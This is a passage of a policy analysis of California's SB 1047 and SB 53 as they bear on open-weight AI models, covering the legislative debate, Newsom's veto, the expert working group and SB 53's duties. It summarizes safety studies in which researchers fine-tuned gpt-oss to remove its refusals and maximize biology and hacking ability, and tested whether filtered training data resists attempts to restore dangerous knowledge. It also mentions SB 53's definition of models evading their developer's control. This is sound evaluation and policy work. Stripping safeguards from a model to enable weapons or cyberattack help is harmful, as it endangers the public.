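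Mowshowitz was more persuasive about existing law. Anyone harmed by a model, large or small, can already sue its developer for negligence, whereas under SB 1047 only the Attorney General could sue, and only over the largest models. He argued that the bill could not ban a lawful business, because if publishing a model would be negligent, existing law already makes the developer liable for the resulting harm, and if it wouldn't be, the bill doesn't forbid it.

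The dilemma is convincing about damages after a catastrophe but less convincing about the period before one. Negligence law generally lets victims claim compensation once they have suffered harm. The bill's release prohibition would have applied on the day of release, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to block the release. The bill would also have required the developer to publish a redacted protocol and give the state an assessment of the remaining risks, both of which would have helped a plaintiff. Mowshowitz rightly counted these as advantages of the bill, but they would also have changed a developer's legal position.

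In defending the status quo, Ball credited broad liability waivers with much of the success of open-source software. But a waiver in a license binds only the people who accept the license, and the victims of a cyberattack on a power grid usually have not accepted it.

Supporters also relied on the bill's limits on causation. Mowshowitz argued that Meta had no problem under the bill if attackers could do the same damage without Llama. But if they needed Llama and no reasonable precaution would stop them, Mowshowitz saw a real danger that Meta had to address before publishing the model.

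The supporters' most forthright reply is that the bill should stop such a release. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," Mowshowitz told Lee. He invited opponents to say openly that companies should publish models even when doing so negligently risks catastrophe. Some might have said so, arguing that open models do more good than harm overall. But on the usual meaning of negligence, a court would already have weighed that good against the risk in deciding whether a release was negligent, so an opponent would have to argue that courts weigh it badly.

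The reply depends on the assumption that the bill would stop only models that a court would find too dangerous, but Lee's cautious lawyer might also stop models that a court would have allowed.

### Three different claims

In the debate, "ban" could mean prohibiting all open-weight frontier models, prohibiting only those above some level of danger, or creating legal risk that would deter companies from publishing them. Each claim needs different evidence, and the enrolled text supports some more than others.

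As written, SB 1047 would not have banned every open-weight frontier model. The bill covered models based on their size and cost, and did not presume them dangerous. A developer could have published a covered model's weights without anyone's permission if it had tested the model, attacked it as a determined misuser would, and found that it gave no serious help with mass-casualty weapons or the bill's other critical harms.

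Section 22603(c) would have banned the release of models above some level of danger. It applied equally to open and closed models but would have stopped open ones at a lower level of danger. Suppose two companies train models that could help a novice make a pathogen. One offers its model through an API with identity checks, filters and monitoring, which bring the risk down to a reasonable level. The other wants to publish its weights and can't use any of those measures. The first company could lawfully release its model and the second could not. Wiener's statement that the bill did "nothing to stifle" open-source development was therefore too strong. Opponents seldom said how dangerous a model had to be for the ban to apply, which matters because a ban that takes effect next year is very different from one that takes effect only at a level no model has reached.

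The bill's text alone cannot show whether SB 1047 would have deterred companies from releasing open weights, but undefined terms such as "unreasonable" and "materially" made that more likely. Deterrence was also more likely because nobody can recall published weights after a court disagrees with the developer. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who opposed the bill, told a Y Combinator event in July that he would struggle to know what he had to do to comply. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, opponents' "ultimate fear" was that companies like Meta would close their models.

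Lofgren offered the closest thing to evidence, noting that Meta had recently declined to release advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe because of the rules there. That shows Meta was willing to withhold a product over legal uncertainty, but it could still sell elsewhere. SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Meta could hardly exclude its home state, so the same tactic would have hurt its business far more.

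The August amendments reduced the deterrent by limiting civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger and by adopting a standard familiar to courts. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody could observe how much of the deterrent remained.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it reported an experiment close to what SB 1047 would have required. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), their paper on the experiment, criticized developers who measured only how often the released version of a model refused unsafe requests, since attackers would not use that version.

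The researchers imagined a technically skilled attacker who had a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero with little loss of ability, which confirms the premise that refusals can be removed after a model is released. They then trained it to solve biology problems using web search, and on 264 hacking puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text.

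The comparison model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. On four internal biology tests, the hostile version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 on average and scored three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It did worse than o3 at hacking, and without hints it could not complete any attacks on a simulated network.

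OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field. It also found that on most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome and ran most of the tests itself. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was small, that better software around the model might have brought out more of its ability, and that several results were too noisy to distinguish between models. They gave rival open models no hostile training and so probably underestimated them, which biased the comparison against OpenAI.

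The model was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. At six operations per parameter per token, a model with 120 billion parameters would need about 139 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, roughly nine times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. The experiment is therefore more useful for showing how a developer could test a covered model than for predicting whether one would pass.

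### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Refusals are easy to remove because the knowledge a model refuses to share is still in its weights. EleutherAI, which had signed the open-source letter of August 2024, worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, on keeping such knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

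Their filter first searched each document for suspicious terms. The stricter version removed any document with at least two from the training data, about 8% of the total in the main stage. A less strict version passed some suspicious documents to a small classifier trained to distinguish dangerous biology from harmless biology. Filtering added less than 1% to training computation, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

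The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 training steps, while protections that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred.

That is a large relative improvement, but the attack was small by the bill's standards. The next table uses the earlier assumptions of $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization.

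| Modification | Computation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by O'Brien and colleagues on a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP | $17 |
| The same 300 million tokens on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B | 7.3 × 10^20 FLOP | $1,000 |
| Attacker imagined by Wallace and colleagues | 7 × 10^23 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP | $1 million to $10 million |
| Point where SB 1047 made the fine-tuner responsible | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | $42 million |

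O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, since the fairly harmless collection they used, together with its test questions, cost its makers more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

Filtering also failed against a simpler attack, in which the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would, and the filtered models could use it. Adding a second defense, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, largely stopped this attack, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. The researchers note that an attacker who can already find the information gains less from the model.

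How thoroughly a developer filters training data seems to matter. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as a similar OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved.

### The narrowing gap in cyber skills

Evidence from 2026 is less favorable to open-weight developers. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that the institute tested both specific tasks and simulated networks, and that the open models cost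 much less to run.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models.

The months-long gap between closed and open models bears on Lee's argument about defenders, though it doesn't show whether any model is too dangerous to publish. If closed models have a skill first, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get an unmonitored version. Defenders can make many repairs in seven months but fewer in four, and hospitals and water companies are often slow to install them. The institute warned that defenders were losing time to prepare.

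The narrowing gap also gives each new publisher the excuse that one more open model would change little. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned of faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that AI's offensive skills could no longer be reserved for well-meaning users, and agreed. A developer could cite that view, but Wallace and colleagues reject the excuse as a sufficient defense because small changes can add up.

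SB 1047 would have only partly excused developers on the grounds that attackers could have found the same help elsewhere. Its exclusion for publicly accessible information did not count information available from other covered models, so developers of covered models could not have used one another's releases to excuse their own. The exclusion also concerned only information, so it did not apply to a model that carried out an attack itself. Where the exclusion did not apply, a developer would have had to argue that attackers already had equally good tools and that its model had therefore not materially enabled the harm.

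### Could a developer have shown reasonable care?

If SB 1047 had become law and a company had trained a covered model about as capable as gpt-oss, attacked it as OpenAI did, and got the same results, the company could very probably have shown reasonable care. The bill told courts to consider how rigorously a developer had investigated and how its protocol compared with those of its peers, and many developers that released weights earlier had measured little more than refusals. The Attorney General could have objected that the attacker in the experiment spent at most a quarter of what the bill made the developer answer for. But few attackers have $42 million, and the company could reasonably have extrapolated from the smaller test, especially if more training was already bringing little improvement.

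Such a company would probably also have complied with the release prohibition, because the tests were evidence of low risk as well as effort. This is the best reason to reject the claim that the bill would have banned every open-weight frontier model.

If the hostile version had turned out to give novices real help with a pathogen, the developer would have had a written record that its model was dangerous without refusals, and proof that refusals could be removed. Publishing the weights anyway would have been very hard to defend. The developer's best option would have been to filter the data and retrain the model, at a cost of perhaps $100 million or more, and then show that the new version resisted attack. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that this might work for biology but doesn't establish it, because its models took less than a four-thousandth of the computation that would have brought a model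 under the bill, and the researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

Filtering would also have raised the standard of care because it takes so little computation. In 2024, a developer could have said that nobody knew how to build a safeguard that would survive release. After August 2025, it would have had to explain why it had left out such a safeguard when filtering would have used less than 1% of its training computation. It would also have had to decide before training began, since filtering can't remove knowledge from a finished model.

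Hacking is the harder case. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. Skill at hacking grows out of ordinary programming, one of the main things customers want from a model, so a developer can't filter it out without ruining the product. If a covered model could attack infrastructure on its own, its developer could have argued little in court except that the model helped defenders and that similar models existed elsewhere. A judge might have accepted those arguments in a year when the best open models could not finish a simulated attack. As open models improved, the developer's lawyers would have found it harder to recommend releasing the weights, while a closed competitor could have sold the same abilities to vetted customers whose access it could cut off.

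## Governor Newsom's veto and the expert report that followed

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so no court had to decide how dangerous an open-weight model must be before the bill would block its release. Many people who publish or build on open-weight models had asked him to veto it. But he did not mention open source in his veto message, and one of its main arguments, taken literally, would justify regulating more open-weight developers than the bill would have.

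### The final votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May.

The final Assembly count was almost certainly 48 to 16, although *California's big AI regulation bill will likely head to Gov. Gavin Newsom's desk*, published by LAist on the day of the vote, reported 41 to 9. The two counts probably come from different times that day. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the 80-member Assembly, and members can add their votes later the same day if doing so doesn't change the result. FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking website, also records 48 votes in favor.

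The law firm Gibson Dunn (2024) explained that the bill would become law without Newsom's signature unless he vetoed it by the end of September. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote of both houses, but the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* called overrides unusual. An override would have required 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received, and 27 in the Senate.

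### The campaign for a veto

On 15 August, before the full Assembly voted, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) lists Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They argued that methods for measuring and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers while neglecting deepfakes and disinformation.

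On open source, the eight called it unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products," and said developers could hardly certify outcomes without infringing users' rights, including privacy. The bill never required complete control. The objection to certification was a fairer criticism of the July text, which required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, than of the version that came out of committee the same day.

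Lofgren and Eshoo wrote again four days later, this time to the Assembly's speaker. They credited open source and open science with many of the innovations behind modern AI, and worried that this work would move to another jurisdiction. They preferred to prevent chemical, biological and nuclear attacks through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. Such controls could stop an attacker using any model, without restricting open-weight developers. They would not protect against cyberattacks, however, which need no comparable materials.

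Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill, arguing that it could stifle innovation. Meta held events to rally San Francisco startups against it, according to a news story on the website of the National Organization for Women, which supported the bill. Government Technology wrote that the congressional letter echoed the concerns of Meta and venture investors about models that anyone can repurpose for free.

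CalChamber (2024) reported Fei-Fei Li's warning that restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, because computer science students learn by studying open-weight models. The bill put no duties on those students, so her warning depended on the prediction that companies would stop publishing weights.

Some opponents accepted that the August amendments had been made in good faith but still wanted a veto. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) said that no amendment could fix the bill's basic fault, that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, told Roll Call that a developer could run the proper safety tests and still be liable after someone else modified its model and caused harm. He compared this to blaming the producer of a raw material. His claim overstated developers' liability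 under the enrolled bill, which required only reasonable care.

Supporters answered the congressional letter point by point. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a page on the SafeSecureAI campaign's website, Encode Justice rejected the claim that the bill bound developers to federal testing guidance that didn't exist yet. The bill didn't require developers to follow the guidance, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had published some in July. Encode also disputed that the bill would slow open-source innovation. Public Citizen and other groups joined a letter, published as Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047*, which stressed that the bill targeted companies spending over $100 million on a model. That point addressed the concerns of startups worried about their own training runs, but not of those worried about losing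 access to Meta's next model.

### Newsom's remark of 17 September

Newsom had not yet decided on the bill when he spoke at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco, but his remarks there gave the clearest sign of his thinking. He said the bill might have a "chilling effect," particularly in the open-source community. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) quotes his worry about California's position in the industry: "We dominate this space, and I don’t want to lose that." He said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and that some of the other AI bills on his desk were "more surgical."

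An *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill had used similar language. The letter, which was collecting signatures by the previous day, predicted that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and have a "downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. "Chilling effect" is a common phrase, so the overlap proves little about where he got it.

### The arguments in the veto message

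In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom first objected to defining covered models by cost and computation. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous.

gpt-oss-120b's 2025 biology results give some support to the claim about smaller models, since the bill would almost certainly not have covered that model. But a gap in a law is normally a reason to extend the law. The gap would justify a veto only if the harm from false reassurance outweighed the benefits of the rules on large models, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would.

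He also objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The developer of a large model that answers customers' questions about refunds would have had the same duties as the developer of one that helps run a power grid.

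Mowshowitz replied that the bill restricted no functions. Its test was whether a model was safe to release, and a general-purpose model that is safe enough to release can do any job. His reply is strongest for open weights. When Meta publishes a model, it can't know whether the next person to download it will use it to write poems or attack a water company, so a developer can't base its precautions on a deployment that hasn't happened. Newsom's objection makes more sense for ordinary harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, where the danger depends largely on the setting and the employer can be held to account.

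Newsom's last major objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities." He seems to have meant a study of what models can do now and how quickly that is changing. He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, which was developing guidance on national security risks, and to his own agencies' work on threats to critical infrastructure. He also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, but didn't discuss the state agency's power to revise the bill's compute thresholds every year.

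Newsom also rejected some of the opponents' arguments in his message. He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. On this last point he disagreed with Lofgren and Eshoo, who had wanted the state to defer to the federal government, and with Meta, which had complained of state-by-state regulation.

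### What the message would mean for open-weight developers

SB 1047's thresholds exempted most people who work with open weights from its duties. For example, a university laboratory that spent $50,000 adapting a downloaded model to design proteins would have had no duties under the bill, because its spending was far below the threshold. Yet some of the skills that help such a small, specialized model design a medicine might also help it design a toxin. To answer Newsom's first objection, legislators would have had to consider covering developers like this laboratory.

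Such a rule could have applied more broadly than the performance test that the legislature dropped in June, which covered cheap models only if they performed about as well as a leading general-purpose model. A specialized model can be dangerous in one subject and poor at everything else, so regulators would have had to examine many more models, including the fine-tunes that hobbyists and small companies publish every day.

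Newsom's second objection suggests a different kind of law that regulates how models are used. Open-weight developers might prefer it because a hospital that runs a downloaded model would be responsible for its patients' treatment, rather than the company that published the weights. The duties would then fall on the people and companies that adapt and deploy open models, many of them small businesses.

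Mowshowitz doubted that publishers would escape rules on use either. He argued that anyone who releases weights makes a model available in California for every use, and that once people saw open models breaking a long list of these rules, legislators would target the publishers. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, also disliked regulating uses. He pointed out that a Newsom executive order already required state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, and he feared that such paperwork would spread. Timothy Lee still favored regulating uses, though he recognized that the rules could become more burdensome than SB 1047.

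Rules on use also do little to prevent the catastrophes SB 1047 targeted. A person planning a biological attack is already breaking the law and won't be deterred by a rule about high-risk deployments. If that person can download a model's weights, the company that decides whether to publish them is the last one able to take precautions.

### What is known about his reasons

The veto message and the September remarks, which are the best evidence of why Newsom acted, show that he worried about the state's economy, doubted the evidence for catastrophic risk and disliked the bill's focus on large models. His remark at Dreamforce shows that he had open source in mind twelve days before the veto. Why he left it out of the message is unknown. He may have thought the August amendments had dealt with it, or preferred arguments with wider appeal.

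In his veto message, Newsom praised federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety." The same words appear in CalChamber's account of Lofgren's 7 August letter to Wiener. Newsom's staff may well have drawn on her letter. If so, they borrowed her language about evidence and left out her prediction that developers would stop releasing open models. On the day of the veto, Lofgren commended Newsom in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats and repeated that any framework should rest on "empirical data."

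Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow. He argued that a broader bill would have been more likely to be vetoed, and that nobody from the governor's office was known to have asked Wiener for one. He suggested three other motives: fear for the industry, successful lobbying, and Newsom's presidential ambitions. The journalist Kelsey Piper directly blamed lobbyists. Newsom's own words directly support only the first motive, fear for the industry. The lobbying was intense, but that doesn't establish what effect it had. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on a bill this divisive could depend on how persuasive his most recent caller had been.

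Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm had fought the bill, thanked Newsom for siding with "freedom to compute." Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight and said companies' voluntary safety commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public."

### The Working Group's report

Newsom announced with the veto that outside experts would help the state design better rules. They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Li led with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had vocally opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million. Mowshowitz took her appointment as a sign that investors had won Newsom over, but the group's conclusions were less friendly to the industry than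 he expected.

The expert group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, appeared on 17 June 2025. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release for Senator Scott Wiener's next bill, his office described the report's approach as "trust, but verify" and acknowledged that the group had endorsed no specific legislation. Wiener quoted the passages that helped him, but one is significant because it concerns the risk that Newsom had treated as unproven. Relying partly on the companies' own test results, the group found that evidence of models helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had grown since its draft of March 2025.

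The group accepted thresholds as imperfect but necessary. It considered training compute the most attractive of the cost-based measures, but advised legislators to combine it with other measures, such as a model's effects after release, for most purposes. It also wanted the state to be able to replace outdated measures, not just update their numbers. That answers Newsom's demand for adaptability better than SB 1047 did, because the bill fixed its dollar figures in law. Measuring effects by the number of users would be difficult for open-weight models, because a developer can count downloads but not the people using each copy.

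**Transparency.** The group thought developers disclosed too little about their training data, safety and security practices, pre-release testing, and effects on the public. It recommended more public disclosure, backed by outside evaluation and whistleblower protections, so that the public wouldn't have to take companies at their word. Open-weight developers can describe their tests as easily as closed developers can. Outsiders can also check an open-weight developer's claims more thoroughly once they have the weights, but by then it is too late for a warning to stop the release.

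The expert group proposed requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. User reports matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a hospital or security researcher running a local copy may see a failure that the developer cannot observe. The group suggested starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it with experience.

The report's main recommendations neither exempt open-weight models nor impose special duties on them. But the emphasis on disclosure avoids the central conflict in SB 1047, because a company can publish both its safety practices and its weights, while a ban on release may force it to keep the weights private.

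The report only partly met Newsom's call for evidence. The group assembled existing research and recommended ways to collect more, but it didn't forecast when a model of a given size would become dangerous. It allowed for thresholds based on a model's effects, which partly addressed his complaint about deployment. It offered little on smaller, specialized models because its subject was the frontier, and it didn't propose specific penalties to serve as the "severe consequences for bad actors" he had asked for. In SB 53, Wiener adopted the recommendations on disclosure and incident reporting.

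## California's SB 53: disclosure in place of liability

SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but it doesn't prohibit the release of any model. The bill, Wiener's second, began as a measure on whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. He added the disclosure duties in July 2025, after Newsom's expert group reported, and legislators narrowed them over the summer. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate accepted the final version 29 to 8 on 13 September.

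### Duties on two kinds of developer

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person or company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers below the revenue threshold need only include a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

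Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

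Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they recognize dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and review the safeguards before deciding to release a model. Their transparency reports must summarize their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

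A catastrophic risk, in the statute, is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
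- carries out a cyberattack, or commits an act such as murder, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law sets no civil penalty for smaller frontier developers that neglect the same duties, although their employees can sue over retaliation.

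### What SB 53 leaves out

The largest omission is SB 1047's release prohibition. Under SB 53, a large developer whose tests show that a model can help a novice make a pathogen must publish a summary of the results, but it may release the weights at the same time.

SB 53 also has no shutdown requirement for developers or for the cloud companies that rent them computers. It doesn't require outside audits. A large developer has to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside assessment.

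SB 53 also omits the term "covered model derivative" and the duty to take reasonable care against harm from modified copies. The legislature found that public safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but such a finding creates no duty by itself.

Developers remain liable under existing negligence law, because SB 53 adds to other legal duties without replacing them. The victim of an attack could still sue the developer of the model involved, and might use the developer's published framework as evidence of what it knew and had promised to do. SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General seek damages.

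SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks rather than a state standard for release. If a company's framework commits it to withholding any model that gives novices real help with a pathogen, publishing such a model breaks the law. Publishing the same model probably doesn't break the law if the framework only commits the company to weighing the risks against the benefits. A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The text appears to allow a company to weaken its framework, publish a model's weights the next day and disclose the change four weeks later, after it is too late to recall the weights.

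### The text in July and September 2025

The bill was stricter in the summer of 2025 than the final law. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, sets out amendments that Wiener had agreed to. The table compares that text with the law.

| Subject | July committee text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $100 million | Developers above 10^26 FLOP with revenue over $500 million, counting affiliates |
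| Developers above 10^26 FLOP with less revenue | No duties | Short transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower rules |
| Shutdown | Disclose whether the developer can promptly shut down copies it owns and controls | Nothing |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Decision to release | Explain the reasoning and the limits of the tests | Summarize the assessments and their results |
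| Model first crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds | Report it as an incident | No such report |
| Unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or theft | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on danger, knowledge and repetition | $1 million |
| Changing who is covered | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, on a state department's advice |

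The bill that reached the committee in July covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of revenue. The committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare startups, and the September amendments raised it to $500 million.

The higher revenue threshold reduced the number of companies with the full set of duties, but the same amendments created a lower tier with no revenue condition. For example, a nonprofit with an income of $20 million might obtain enough donated computing power to train an open-weight model above 10^26 FLOP. The July text would not have covered this nonprofit. The enacted law requires it to publish a short report at release and to tell the state about critical incidents, but specifies no penalty if it fails to do so.

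The shutdown disclosure was later removed. Committee staff had stressed that it would only require developers to say whether they could shut down their own copies, not to be able to do so. The staff did not mention open-weight copies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes the 5 September text, which no longer included the provision.

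Open-weight developers gained little from the removal of the shutdown disclosure. A company that published weights and also ran the model on its own servers would have had to answer one question about those servers. The public lost a simple way to compare companies, although a developer can still describe its shutdown plans where its framework covers incident response.

When legislators deleted that item, they also deleted a limit that protected open-weight developers. The July text required procedures for monitoring incidents only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer." The enacted law requires a framework to cover "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" and doesn't mention whether the developer controls the model.

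Successive bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that legislators removed the audits before the September rewrite, while the bill still called a company's plan a "safety and security protocol." The expert group had recommended outside evaluation, and the July analysis had included a long defense of audits that compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams.

For open-weight models, the public probably lost the most when legislators removed the duty to explain a release. The July version of the bill would have required a company to publish its reasons for releasing each model, how it made the decision and the limits of the tests it relied on. A developer would have had to argue in public that the benefits of publishing weights justified a risk it could never reverse. The enacted law requires only summaries of the assessments, their results, the involvement of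 outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework.

The maximum penalty for large companies with repeated, knowing and dangerous violations fell from $10 million in the July text to $1 million in the enacted law. But the change in penalties may have hurt large companies that make harmless mistakes. Under the July text, an unknowing and harmless violation, such as a late report, carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a first offender could avoid it by correcting the problem within 30 days. The enacted law has no such grace period, but it ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a court is unlikely to impose anything near $1 million for a late report.

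### Applying the law to an open-weight release

Suppose a large frontier developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to publish its weights under a standard open license.

Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deployment. GovBuddy's copy of the statute defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software." That wording fits an open-weight release better than API access, which normally lets customers use a model but not copy it.

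The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company can send a model to outside testers without first publishing a report. A developer would have a weak argument for applying the exclusion to weights that anyone could download under a research-only license, because most people would want to use the model rather than evaluate it for the developer.

The framework has to cover security for "unreleased model weights," so the developer's duty to secure its weights ends if it publishes them. A duty to protect all weights from outsiders would have made open release impossible.

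The law doesn't specify how to test a model, so it doesn't expressly require a developer to attack its own model as OpenAI attacked gpt-oss. But its definitions suggest that a developer should consider such attacks, because a catastrophic risk can arise from deployment, which includes making a model available for modification. If a developer measured only how often its model refused dangerous requests, and then said that publishing the weights posed little risk, the Attorney General could call the statement misleading. The developer would have a defense if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but that defense has become harder to use since Wallace and colleagues showed how easily refusals can be removed.

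The developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases the weights. A model card, the technical summary that companies often publish with a model, is enough if it contains the required information. The license can supply the restrictions on use. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it generally must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

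The law requires no waiting period between the report and the release, which suits closed models better than open ones. If an outside expert reads the report on the day of release and finds a serious mistake, only a closed developer can still withdraw the model. A waiting period would have given experts time to object before the release.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower for cyberattacks than for weapons, which favors open-weight developers. The July text included a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack," but the enacted law covers only attacks that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a downloaded model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack probably falls outside the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion, because the gang provides the oversight. Expert-level help with a biological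 weapon counts no matter how closely a person supervises the model.

The exclusion for public information is narrower in SB 53 than in SB 1047. SB 1047 would have excused a developer if a smaller model not covered by the bill already provided the same information. SB 53 excuses a developer only if the information is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't defend a release by showing that another company's open-weight model already gives the same answer.

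### Incidents involving copies the developer can't see

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected in July that the reporting duty was "fundamentally incompatible" with how both open-source and closed AI systems work. They argued that a developer can't report what happens in a system someone else runs. SB 1047 had avoided the problem by limiting incident reports to models and derivatives the developer controlled. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report instead of 72 hours, but doesn't limit the duty to copies they control.

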